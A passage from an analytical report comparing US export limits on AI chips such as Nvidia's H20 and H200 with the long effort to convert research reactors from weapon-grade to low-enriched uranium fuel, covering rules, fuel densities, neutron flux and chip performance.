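| H20 | 2,368 | 2.91 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | arithmetic |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.45 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | none |

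The H20 is much weaker than the H800 at arithmetic but better on every other measure in the table. Which chip is better overall therefore depends on whether the buyer wants it for training or inference.

### April 2025: memory bandwidth and a letter

In December 2024, before it acted against the H20, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an accelerator. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes these controls. Under them, a Chinese firm could not freely buy this memory by itself, but it could still buy 96 GB of it inside every H20.

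In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that buyers might use such chips in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for the MI308, its chip for the Chinese market.

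The requirement covered the H20 because of its interconnect bandwidth and memory bandwidth, which Nvidia had left intact or improved. BIS restored interconnect bandwidth as a criterion eighteen months after dropping it, and added memory bandwidth, which it had expressly excluded from the 2022 test. The H20 still fell below the TPP and density thresholds, which did not change.

BIS can impose a licence requirement by writing to a company, which is much quicker than amending a rule but less clear. Under the 2023 rule, an engineer can work out from a chip's data sheet whether it needs a licence. The April requirement, as Nvidia described it, used the H20 itself as the standard and gave no general formula, so a designer could not tell how far a successor's memory and interconnect would have to be cut back to be acceptable. That uncertainty may have been useful to BIS, since it makes it harder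 to design a chip to the limit.

### January 2026: the H200 and conditions on the sale

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The TPP ceiling is more than four times the 2023 limit of 4,800. However, every chip under the new policy still needs a licence, whereas a chip below the 2023 limit could often go to China without one.

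BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 is about a quarter below each ceiling. The MI325X is closer to both, with a TPP of 20,800 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, according to *BIS Reverses Course*, an account of the rule by the data-centre firm Introl. Exporters must also declare a chip's interconnect bandwidth, but BIS set no ceiling for it.

The H200 is an ordinary commercial product that Nvidia did not downgrade for export. It matches the H100's computing performance, has larger and faster memory, and has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. It trails the best American chips mostly because it is older. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin chips, and Nvidia had stopped shipping it and related chips to China by November 2026.

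Much of the January rule sets conditions on the sale rather than the chip. For each product, BIS capped the combined TPP of all units exported to China or Macau at 50% of the combined TPP of the units shipped for use in the United States since the product went on sale. If American customers have received 100,000 H200s, no more than 50,000 can go to China, and the allowance grows with American sales. The exporter must also certify that its Chinese orders will not delay American ones or divert factory capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users.

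The cap also discourages companies from designing chips to fit the threshold. BIS limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, and applicants must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, has no American shipments, so its cap, set at half of those shipments, would be zero. Read literally, the rule gives Nvidia no reason to design another such chip for the new ceilings.

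BIS also requires checks on the buyer. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. It must describe the physical security at the site and obtain an account of how the recipient screens its own customers, because a data centre can rent out its chips to remote users. The applicant must also list any intended remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A buyer that rents out computing power needs permission from BIS before giving an undisclosed user the weights of a model trained on the chips.

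Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory has to confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and hold no financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample it chooses from each batch. Exports from other countries don't qualify, so chips made in Asia have to pass through the United States first.

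The laboratory can confirm that the chips match the application, much as an analyst can measure the enrichment of a fuel sample, but its tests cannot show who will use them. For that, BIS depends largely on what the buyer tells the exporter, although the agency reserves the right to verify the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. The hardware conditions are therefore the easiest to verify, even though the danger described in the 2022 rule comes from how the chips are used.

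### November 2026: a limit on the total

The next rule dealt with Chinese companies that rent accelerators abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use, because it did not consider them the same threat.

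According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. Dividing 12 million by the TPP of 15,832 calculated above gives 758, which is consistent with that estimate.

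The thresholds for an individual chip appear not to have changed. BIS's summary includes no revision to them, and neither do the lists of changes from Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

BIS made it harder to prove that a chip falls below the thresholds. Contract factories make chips from other firms' designs, and a designer might understate what a chip can do. BIS therefore presumes that certain advanced logic chips belong in the restricted category 3A090.a unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise, for example by proving that BIS has approved the designer. BIS had revised the details of this presumption in April (Bureau of Industry and Security 2026), and the November rule narrowed the ways to overcome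 it for designers in certain countries.

### The uranium line and the chip line

The 20% limit was a judgement, but enrichment is a physical property of uranium that governs how much metal a chain reaction needs. No designer can make fuel that stays below 20% and has a critical mass as small as that of weapon-grade uranium. TPP is less closely tied to the danger that concerns BIS. It measures peak arithmetic performance, which is one of several things that make an accelerator useful, and Nvidia showed with the H20 that a designer can reduce TPP while improving some of the others.

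Reactor engineers also worked within a limit by improving something it didn't restrict, the density of uranium in the fuel. Higher density helps a reactor recover its neutron flux but does little for a bomb-maker, because the critical mass of LEU is large even in solid metal. Nvidia kept TPP below 2,400 and raised memory bandwidth, which helps every user of the chip, including military ones. A shopping chatbot and a military planning system can run on the same kind of model and perform the same calculations, so chip designers have no obvious equivalent of uranium density, a specification they could improve for civil users alone.

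The chip limit has also changed far more often than the uranium limit, which stayed at 20% for decades, although governments did not always keep to it. BIS included interconnect bandwidth in the chip limit in 2022 and dropped it in 2023. The government brought it back for H20-class chips in April 2025. In January 2026, BIS set a ceiling on memory bandwidth but not on interconnect bandwidth.

Some of this movement was unavoidable because chips keep getting faster, while uranium-235 behaves as it did in 1954. The H100 has more than three times the TPP of its predecessor, the A100. A fixed TPP limit would cover more of the market with each generation and eventually catch ordinary products, so BIS would have had to revise its numbers even if it had chosen the best possible specifications at the start. But faster chips don't explain why BIS removed interconnect bandwidth and then needed it again.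 BIS needed it again because Nvidia built the H20 around the specifications that BIS was no longer counting.

The two policies have moved in opposite directions on quantity. Uranium regulators dropped Hafstad's cap on the kilograms a country could hold. BIS began with limits on each chip and none on the number sold, then in 2026 added the 50% cap on shipments and the 12 million TPP limit on remote access. Seven H20s have a higher combined TPP than one H200, at least on paper, so a limit on each chip raises the buyer's cost of computing power without restricting the total. AI developers, unlike research reactor operators, routinely buy in quantities large enough for this to matter.

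## How a reactor keeps its performance on weaker fuel

A reactor that switches from 93% enriched fuel to 19.75% enriched fuel needs about five times as much uranium in the same space. By the late 1980s, RERTR had developed fuels dense enough for most research reactors. The reactors with the highest neutron flux still have no qualified fuel to convert to, and the search for one has taken far longer than planned.

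### The uranium density a conversion needs

The amount of uranium-235 in a core determines whether the reactor can sustain a chain reaction and how long it can run before it needs fresh fuel. *Using Low-Enriched Uranium in Research Reactors* (Travelli, 1994), written for Argonne, explains that this amount has to stay nearly constant in a conversion. Lowering the enrichment therefore means adding uranium-238, and because the core is hard to enlarge, each cubic centimetre of fuel has to hold more uranium.

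Take a cubic centimetre of fuel that contains 1 gram of uranium enriched to 93%.

uranium-235 in the old fuel = 1 × 0.93 = 0.93 g

uranium needed at 19.75% = 0.93 / 0.1975 = 4.71 g

The uranium-238 rises 54-fold, from 0.07 grams to 3.78 grams. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, so a core with only the original amount of uranium-235 would need refueling sooner. Designers compensate by adding uranium-235. The amount added varies by reactor, but 10% is a reasonable example.

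uranium needed with 10% more uranium-235 = 0.93 × 1.10 / 0.1975 = 5.18 g

Most research reactor fuel consists of plates 1 to 2 millimetres thick, with water flowing between them. In each plate, two outer layers of nearly pure aluminium, called the cladding, enclose an inner layer, called the meat, that contains the uranium. About twenty plates make up a fuel element, and about thirty elements make up a core.

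A designer can fit in more uranium by thickening the meat, but only up to a point, because thicker plates leave less room for the cooling water. RERTR therefore concentrated on raising the meat's uranium density. The meat is normally a dispersion fuel, a compressed mixture of aluminium powder and a powdered uranium compound. Engineers can make it denser in uranium by using less aluminium or by choosing a compound that contains more uranium.

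### Aluminide, oxide and silicide

RERTR began with the two compounds that most plate-fueled HEU reactors already used, uranium aluminide and uranium oxide, and packed more of each into the meat. It then moved to compounds of uranium and silicon (silicides), and later to uranium-molybdenum alloys. The table gives uranium densities in grams per cubic centimetre. Travelli reported the figures for the first three fuels, and those for the molybdenum fuels are approximate. The last column divides each LEU density by 5.18, the factor from the example above, to show the densest 93% enriched fuel that the LEU fuel could replace in a plate of the same dimensions.

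| Fuel | Highest density with HEU in 1978 | Density with LEU | Densest 93% fuel it could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium aluminide dispersion | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| Uranium oxide dispersion | 1.3 | 3.2 | 0.62 |
| Uranium silicide dispersion | not in use | 4.8 | 0.93 |
| Uranium-molybdenum dispersion | not in use | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Monolithic uranium-molybdenum | not in use | about 15 | 2.9 |

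Even the improved aluminide could replace some HEU fuel, because many reactors used fuel with a uranium density well below the 1978 maximum. The University of Michigan's 2-megawatt Ford Nuclear Reactor became RERTR's demonstration project. Its operators loaded the first LEU element in 1981 and replaced the rest of the core over about the next three years.

TRIGA reactors, a common American design for universities, use rods of uranium mixed with zirconium hydride instead of plates. Their HEU fuel held only 0.5 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. The manufacturer, General Atomics, developed a fuel with 3.7 grams, more than seven times as much, which was ample for conversion.

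Silicide made the biggest difference for plate fuel. In July 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the silicide U₃Si₂ for research reactors at densities up to 4.8 grams per cubic centimetre. Engineers call this approval qualification, meaning that a regulator has accepted the evidence that a fuel behaves safely within stated limits. RERTR had tested the fuel in a whole core at the Oak Ridge Research Reactor in Tennessee, where operators introduced it gradually among the old elements. Travelli estimated that the new fuels made conversion technically feasible for about 90% of the reactors that had used HEU from the United States or other Western suppliers when the program began.

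The remaining reactors needed a denser fuel. A related silicide, U₃Si, contains more uranium for each atom of silicon. Argonne and Argentina's atomic energy commission made small test plates of it with up to 6.1 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, and these performed well even after most of their uranium-235 had been consumed. Full-size plates made by the French manufacturer CERCA also survived to a little over half that level of consumption. But other evidence showed that U₃Si loses its crystal structure under irradiation, and RERTR decided that the fuel could not safely be used beyond the conditions of the French tests.

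RERTR also produced samples of two silicide fuels that were more exotic. One embedded U₃Si wires in aluminium and reached 12.9 grams per cubic centimetre. Budget cuts stopped fuel development at the end of 1989, and Travelli wrote in 1994 that the program was still preparing to resume it. By then, the reactors that were hardest to convert had been delayed by more than four years.

### The failure of the first molybdenum fuel

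Uranium metal is denser than any of its compounds, but it swells and distorts badly in a reactor. Adding molybdenum keeps the metal in a crystal structure that tolerates irradiation better. Developers first ground the alloy into powder and mixed it with aluminium, as they had done with silicide. With an alloy of 7% molybdenum by weight, this dispersion could reach about 8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, but the aluminium between the particles kept it from going much higher.

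In 2003 the fuel seemed a promising candidate for converting FRM II, the Technical University of Munich's research reactor. At the end of 2004, some test plates swelled excessively and burst open during irradiation in American and European test reactors, according to FRM II's *Facts on research and implication of the conversion*.

The fuel's weakness was that the alloy reacted with the surrounding aluminium under irradiation, forming a new layer around each alloy particle. Gas from the splitting uranium collected in pores along this layer, and as the pores joined up, the pressure forced the plate apart. Developers added silicon to the aluminium to slow the reaction, and later tried coating the particles to keep the metals apart. Tests around 2013 showed that these improvements were not enough for FRM II.

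The alternative was to leave out the aluminium powder. A monolithic fuel plate contains a solid foil of uranium alloy, with 10% molybdenum, inside the aluminium cladding. The foil has far less surface than a powder, and a thin layer of zirconium separates it from the cladding. Without aluminium in the meat, the density rises to about 15 grams per cubic centimetre. But instead of pressing powder, the manufacturer has to roll a brittle, reactive metal into a thin, even foil and bond it to the other layers. The National Academies cited manufacturing difficulties with monolithic fuel and its unexpected failures in irradiation tests among the reasons for the American program's delays.

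FRM II has little choice but to wait for monolithic fuel. The reactor already uses silicide, the fuel that RERTR developed for conversions, but with uranium enriched to 93%, a decision that caused a long political dispute in Germany. The densest part of its fuel holds 3 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. LEU fuel would need 4.71 times as much uranium, or 14.1 grams per cubic centimetre, just to hold the same amount of uranium-235, before adding any extra. No dispersion fuel comes close to that density. Calculations in November 2022 showed that the reactor could in theory run on monolithic LEU fuel, and the university chose that fuel in 2023.

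### The present state of testing

A failed test mainly causes delay. FRM II's operators allow one to two years to design an irradiation test and a year to make the plates. Irradiation takes another year, including a wait for the radioactivity to decay, and examining the plates takes one to two more. Each round lasts four to six years, and developers can't run all the rounds at once because the design of each test depends on the results of the last.

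The Technical University of Munich's *Important fuel test for FRM II successful* (December 2025) reports that, in the latest round of testing, two monolithic plates withstood two operating cycles in BR2, a Belgian test reactor, under the conditions expected in FRM II. The French company Framatome, which now owns CERCA, made the plates, and this was the first realistic irradiation test of its manufacturing process. Two plates are a small sample, but earlier fuels had failed similar tests.

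World Nuclear News' *EU project seeks to develop new research reactor fuel* describes EU-CONVERSION, a €12.8 million project that will irradiate molybdenum and silicide fuels in BR2 in 2027 and 2028. Earlier tests of these fuels reached a heat flux of 470 watts per square centimetre of plate. The new test will exceed 500 watts per square centimetre to see how the fuels behave beyond normal operating limits, and the analysis will continue until 2030. FRM II applied for a licence to convert without waiting for these results, but as of 2026 no regulator had qualified a suitable fuel for it.

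BR2 is closer to conversion because its operator, the nuclear research centre SCK CEN, chose a different fuel. By 2009, BR2's engineers had concluded that uranium-molybdenum dispersion fuel would work in their reactor if someone could manufacture and qualify it. They will now use a denser silicide fuel than the version approved in 1988, which had 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. Framatome delivered three test elements in April 2025, and World Nuclear News' *Framatome to supply low-enriched fuel for Belgium's BR2 research reactor* quotes the company as saying that they went through a representative series of cycles without any reported defect. SCK CEN has since signed a supply contract.

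BR2 is a 100-megawatt reactor that makes about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99. It still runs on 93% enriched uranium from the United States, which last approved an export licence for the fuel in May 2023, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Belgian BR2 reactor prepares conversion to LEU fuel* (2026). SCK CEN submitted its safety case for LEU to the Belgian regulator in April 2026.

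The safety case took about a decade of work with Argonne, partly because BR2 has no standard core. The reactor runs seven cycles a year of about thirty days each, and its operators may rearrange the fuel and experiments between cycles, so the engineers had to show that LEU would be safe across the whole range of uses. *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (Hale, 2026) reports that SCK CEN hopes for approval in 2027 and would begin converting soon afterwards. It had earlier planned to switch in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian research reactor tests high-performance LEU fuel*. A decision on whether to run BR2 for another ten years is due after a safety review in late 2026.

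### What happens to the neutron flux

A conversion can succeed as fuel engineering and still leave scientists with fewer neutrons. The reason is that a reactor's power depends on how many uranium-235 nuclei split each second, which is roughly proportional to two quantities:

power ∝ uranium-235 in the core × neutron flux in the fuel

If a designer adds 10% more uranium-235 and keeps the power the same, the flux in the fuel falls to about 1/1.10, or 91%, of its original value. This estimate ignores several complications, such as the plutonium that LEU fuel produces and then partly burns. The flux outside the core, where many experiments and beam tubes are, may also change by a different amount. But the estimate shows why conversion tends to reduce the flux somewhat even when the fuel is dense enough, and why raising the power can restore it.

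RERTR checked its calculations against measurements in the Ford reactor and the Oak Ridge Research Reactor, and Travelli reported excellent agreement. That gives some reason to trust the program's predictions for other reactors. But the most demanding reactors have far higher power densities than Ford's, and none of those still waiting for a new fuel has run on a full LEU core, so the figures for them are all calculated.

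After conversion, FRM II's calculated flux is at most 10% lower on average across its scientific instruments, with power unchanged at 20 megawatts. The reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also runs at 20 megawatts, and the plan has been to keep that power and accept a flux loss of about 10%.

A 10% loss means an experiment needs about 11% more time to collect the same number of neutrons. At FRM II, which runs in 60-day cycles, an instrument that lost the full 10% would need almost 67 days to do what it now does in one cycle. Most users could accept that, but it would leave less time for those further back in the queue.

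The loss is more serious for isotopes such as californium-252 that need several neutron captures. In a short irradiation, the yield after four captures depends on roughly the fourth power of the flux, so a 10% drop in flux could cut production by about a third (0.9⁴ is 0.66). This matters for Oak Ridge's High Flux Isotope Reactor (HFIR), the American source of californium-252.

HFIR's engineers have therefore planned to recover the flux by raising the power from 85 megawatts to between 95 and 100, depending on the fuel. The University of Missouri's reactor would go from 10 megawatts to 12, and MIT's from 6 to 7. These increases of 12% to 20% are about what the formula gives for a core with somewhat more uranium-235.

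A reactor that runs at 20% higher power consumes uranium-235 about 20% faster, so the operator buys more fuel or refuels more often, and has more spent fuel to store. The plates also give off more heat, which may require more cooling, and the regulator has to approve the higher power as well as the new fuel. An operator who was satisfied with the old reactor takes on this work and expense only to keep the same performance.

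The other way to recover flux is to redesign the core. At FRM II, about twenty people are working on a new fuel element. They can rearrange the inside but must keep the outer dimensions, because changing them would require costly modifications in the reactor pool. The Technical University of Munich says that since 2023 its designers have reduced the amount of fuel while maintaining the reactor's scientific performance over the 60-day cycle. If this is right, the final loss of flux could be well under 10%, but the university gave no new flux figure.

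Designers of new reactors have much more freedom, because they can choose the core, the cooling and the position of the experiments to suit LEU from the start. In 1994, Travelli counted eight research reactors built or begun since 1980, and all of them used LEU. Much of the penalty at older reactors therefore comes from fitting new fuel into a machine designed around HEU.

### From 2018 to 2035

In 2009 the Department of Energy planned to convert the 125 remaining HEU research reactors by 2018. It expected to qualify the molybdenum dispersion fuel in 2010 and the monolithic fuel in 2011. By 2016 it had dropped the dispersion fuel to concentrate on the monolithic fuel, and had delayed that fuel's qualification to 2022 and the end of the program to 2035.

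The National Academies named test failures, manufacturing problems and a longer list of reactors as causes of this delay, without saying how much each contributed. The department's list grew from 129 reactors in 2009 to 200 in 2014, partly because it began to include reactors used for defence work.

The easy conversions were also running out. The program converted 18 reactors from 2004 to 2008 but only 9 from 2009 to 2014, while the number of reactors it verified as shut down roughly tripled. Many of the reactors that could use existing fuels had already switched. The remaining reactors needed a new fuel, or their operators and governments had other reasons not to convert.

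The program's total includes shutdowns, which makes fuel engineering seem to have achieved more than it did. Very few of the shutdowns resulted from efforts to reduce HEU use. Most of the reactors had become obsolete, lost their purpose or cost too much to run. The department also counted a reactor as converted once it held a single LEU element. By that measure the Ford reactor converted in 1981, but its spent HEU stayed in Michigan until October 1987. The National Academies committee asked the department to report conversions and shutdowns separately, along with how much HEU remained at reactor sites.

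### The proposal for interim fuel

Because LEU was so far off for the most demanding reactors, the same committee recommended in 2016 that those reactors stop using weapon-grade uranium. They would instead use fuel enriched to 45% or less until a suitable LEU fuel became available, C&EN's *Civilian Reactors Lag In Conversion* reported.

A reactor that switches from 93% to 45% enriched fuel needs 93/45, or 2.07, times as much uranium to keep the same amount of uranium-235. Silicide fuel with 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre could therefore replace 93% fuel with up to 2.3 grams, which covers the densest aluminide and oxide fuels in use when RERTR began. At 30% the factor is 3.1, and the same silicide could replace fuel with up to about 1.5 grams. Many operators could have made the switch with this silicide, which regulators had approved in 1988. FRM II was an exception because its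 3-gram fuel would need 6.2 grams at 45%.

Glaser's scores put the risk of 45% fuel about 70% below that of 93% fuel, so switching to it first would have brought most of the security benefit decades earlier. But an operator would have to convert twice. Each conversion involves a feasibility study, new safety documents, a regulator's approval, a fuel order and sometimes a test of prototype elements. The same specialists are needed for the LEU conversion.

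An interim fuel can also become permanent. The Soviet Union began its own program in 1978 and developed fuel enriched to 36% for the reactors it supplied abroad, but in 1988 it stopped work on fuel enriched to below 20%. That work resumed only after Russian and American institutes agreed to cooperate in 1993.

The high-performance reactors did not adopt the proposal. FRM II lists eight of them outside Russia that still use HEU, all enriched to 93%, including BR2, HFIR and the reactors at NIST, MIT and Missouri. LEU fuel for most of them is still unqualified ten years later, so the committee's case for an interim step looks stronger now than in 2016.

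### The six American reactors

The United States has six high-performance research reactors left to convert. They are HFIR, the reactors at NIST, MIT and Missouri, the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, and the low-power reactor that its operators use to prepare experiments.

In its *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), the Department of Energy proposed ending its effort to convert the six reactors. It requested no new money for the conversions, citing more urgent national security work, and planned to use leftover funds to finish the irradiation tests under way and record the data. Its total request for reactor conversion and uranium supply was $63.4 million, down 56% from $143.2 million the year before.

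Congress kept the 2026 budget at $143.2 million, more than the Department of Energy had requested, and part of the extra money went to the six reactors. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* says the program will spend that part through fiscal 2027. For that year the department requested $117.8 million, which also covers conversions abroad and processing surplus uranium into fuel for new power reactors. The request gives no separate figure for the six reactors and attributes the $25.4 million drop mainly to the extra money they received in 2026, so it appears to include little or nothing new for them.

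The department's account of the conversion program also gives no date for any of the six. The 2022 target for qualifying monolithic fuel has passed. The government tried to end the program's budget one year and Congress restored it the next, which makes it hard to plan the multi-year test rounds the program depends on.

Some of the six may close before their fuel is ready. The department plans to work with the University of Missouri and NIST to make new reactor designs harder to misuse for weapons. If either institution replaces its old reactor with one designed for LEU, it would stop using HEU without converting the old reactor, and the program would count that reactor as a shutdown.

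## What a downgraded chip can still do

To make the H20, Nvidia cut the H100's arithmetic performance by about 85% and slightly raised its memory bandwidth. An H20 therefore takes nearly seven times as long as an H100 to do the calculations that train a model, but it can generate text at about the same speed. That speed has become more valuable since BIS set its 2023 limits, because developers now train models partly on text the models themselves generate.

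### Arithmetic and memory bandwidth

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and do about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition.

When a model reads a prompt, all the tokens are available at the start. The chip can fetch each weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast it works. Writing an answer is slower because each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch all the weights again for every token and spends most of its time waiting for memory. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a chip writing one token at a time does only one or two operations for each byte it fetches. Training resembles reading a prompt, since the text already exists and the chip can process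 many tokens together.

A model with 30 billion weights, each stored in 2 bytes, needs 60 GB to hold them. They fit on either chip, and each token takes 60 billion operations.

time to read a prompt = tokens × 60 billion / operations per second

time to write an answer = tokens × 60 GB / memory bandwidth

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, because the chip also has to calculate how to adjust the weights. Training this model on a trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²³ operations. The table assumes that chips run at half their peak speed in training and at full speed otherwise.

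| Work | What limits it | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a trillion tokens, 1,000 chips | arithmetic | 4.2 days | 28 days |
| Read a 10,000-token prompt | arithmetic | 0.6 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Write 1,000 tokens for one user | memory bandwidth | 17.9 seconds | 15.0 seconds |

A user who submits a 10,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer waits 18.5 seconds with the H100 and 19.1 seconds with the H20. On these figures, the H20 finishes first whenever the prompt is less than about eight times as long as the answer, as when a short question gets a long answer. The H100 is faster for tasks such as writing a short summary of a long document.

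A company serving the public runs many conversations on each chip at once, so the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for every user's next token. Each added user then adds arithmetic but little memory traffic. In this example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users (148 trillion operations per second divided by 4 trillion bytes per second), and the H100 at about 295. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives a corresponding figure of about 214 for the H100 NVL, a variant with slower arithmetic and faster memory. The standard H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users, and with enough users it could generate nearly seven times as many tokens per second.

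Operators often run out of memory before they get that far. The chip stores a record of each conversation and rereads it for every new token. Conversations share the model's weights, but each needs its own record. If each record takes 1 GB, an H100 has room for 20 conversations after loading the weights, and an H20 has room for 36. Both chips need about 24 milliseconds to read their whole memory and write one token in each conversation, so the H20 would write about 1,500 tokens per second and the H100 about 840. Shorter conversations need smaller records, which would restore the H100's advantage. A single figure comparing the two chips at inference is therefore misleading without the length of the conversations and the number of users.

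### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

When BIS wrote its 2023 rule, developers used most of their training computation on text that people had already written. That changed with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, and R1, released in 2025 by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so one reply can run to thousands of tokens.

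Developers build these models with reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and a training step adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The cycle then repeats with the new weights. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) explains that the writing stage, called rollout, depends mostly on memory bandwidth, while the training step needs fast arithmetic. The H20 had seemed least suited to training, but it thus became useful for a large part of it.

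The size of that part varies. The experiments in *OrchestrRL* (2026) used 72 H800s, with 40 writing text and 32 adjusting the weights. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed a model with 8 billion weights as it learned to fix software on 32 H800s. An average cycle took 366 seconds, of which 54% went to writing and reading text, 23% to adjusting the weights, and 15% to setting up the software for the model to work on. A developer with only H20s would still face a serious bottleneck when adjusting the weights.

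Inference was growing before reasoning models arrived. Jensen Huang estimated in February 2024 that it made up 40% of the use of Nvidia's chips, up from 10% six or seven years earlier. IFP cites that estimate, along with a forecast that inference would use 4.5 times as much computing power as training by 2026.

### Published measurements

IFP's claim that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference comes from an article that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2023, within weeks of the rule the chip was designed to meet. The figure nearly matches the 19% difference in memory bandwidth, so it looks like a calculation from the chips' specifications. Researchers who have since timed the H20 have mostly compared it with the H800, which has the same computing speed and memory as the H100 but slower connections between chips.

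The clearest comparison of the H20 and the H800 comes from Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), at two universities and the Chinese company Ant Group. In *AReaL-Hex*, they used reinforcement learning to train models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights on mathematics. At rental prices of $1.85 an hour for an H20 and $5.28 for an H800, generating text cost 2.72 times as much per token on the H800, while the training step cost 3.12 times as much on the H20.

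The rental prices can be divided out to compare the speed of single chips:

H20 writing speed / H800 writing speed = 2.72 × 1.85 / 5.28 = 0.95

H800 training speed / H20 training speed = 3.12 × 5.28 / 1.85 = 8.9

An H20 therefore generated about 95% as much text per hour as an H800, compared with the 119% expected from the specifications. In training, it did about 11% as much work, compared with an expected 15%. As expected, the H20 performed much better relative to the H800 at generating text than in training.

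Gao and colleagues, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, compared six H20s with two H800s, a set that cost about the same. On mathematics problems with long written reasoning, the H20s took 49% to 79% of the H800s' time. On a game that lasts 20 to 100 turns, the H800s were faster, taking as little as 53% of the H20s' time. The model had to read a growing history at every turn, so speed on the game depended on how fast the chips could do arithmetic. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, each H20 ran at 42% to 68% of an H800's speed on the mathematics and, at worst, 18% on the game.

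Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train agents, models that use software over many turns. The H20 handles this work much less well than training on single long answers, which weakens the case that it suits every kind of reinforcement learning.

Peak memory bandwidth can also overstate the speed a user gets. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that an H100 generating text for one user with a model of about 7 billion weights reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth. Delays in starting each small piece of work on the chip explained much of the shortfall. The H20 uses the same design, so its extra bandwidth may make little difference when one person uses a small model.

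Together, the measurements suggest that the H20 is close to the H100 at writing text under favourable conditions and is clearly better value for money, but they don't show that it is 20% ahead in general.

Yan and colleagues also found that H20s and H800s work best together. They compared three clusters with similar rental budgets: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. The mixed cluster finished 1.49 to 2.67 times faster than the others because its H20s generated text while its H800s updated the weights. An H20 is therefore worth more to a developer that already has H800s or smuggled H100s, because it frees those better chips for training, and a limit applied to each chip separately does not account for this benefit.

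### What Chinese developers have trained and served

DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 H800s, the best-known case of a Chinese company training a leading model on downgraded chips. This is strong evidence that the 2022 limit left large-scale training possible. It is weak evidence about the H20, because the H800 had lost only interconnect bandwidth, and matching that cluster's arithmetic throughput would take about 13,700 H20s. IFP, relying on SemiAnalysis for the mix of chips, states that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 largely on H800s and H20s.

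The evidence that a company trained a large model from scratch on H20s is less direct. Tencent's published instructions for its Hunyuan-Large model mention H20s, but they cover only fine-tuning, a smaller job that adapts an already trained model. IFP inferred from the instructions and an independent analysis that Tencent may have used H20s for all of the model's training, which reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

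IFP then calculated that the work would have taken four to nine months on about 2,700 H20s, depending on how efficiently the chips ran. That is roughly the most H20s a company could put in one cluster without meeting the US definition of a supercomputer. IFP thought it more likely that Tencent had used a bigger cluster, possibly in breach of US rules. The calculation suggests that training on H20s was feasible, but it doesn't establish that Tencent used them to train the model.

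Researchers at Chinese companies have documented using H20s for reinforcement learning, including in Ant Group's work with Yan and colleagues and Alibaba's with Gao and colleagues. Alibaba also ran Gao and colleagues' software for a week on more than 3,000 accelerators to train a model with hundreds of billions of weights for its coding product, Qoder. It is unclear how many of those accelerators were H20s.

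The H20 can still run finished models, and IFP cites Reuters reports that orders for it jumped in early 2025 as Chinese firms adopted DeepSeek's models. The Chinese alternative at the time, Huawei's new 910C, was weaker. It reportedly had about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and IFP expected Huawei to run short of components for it.

### Matching an H100 with several H20s

A buyer must connect 6.7 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. Nvidia rates the H20 at 400 watts and the H100 at 700. The rental prices below are the ones Yan and colleagues used, with the H800's price in place of the H100's.

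| | One H100 | 6.7 H20s |
|---|---|---|
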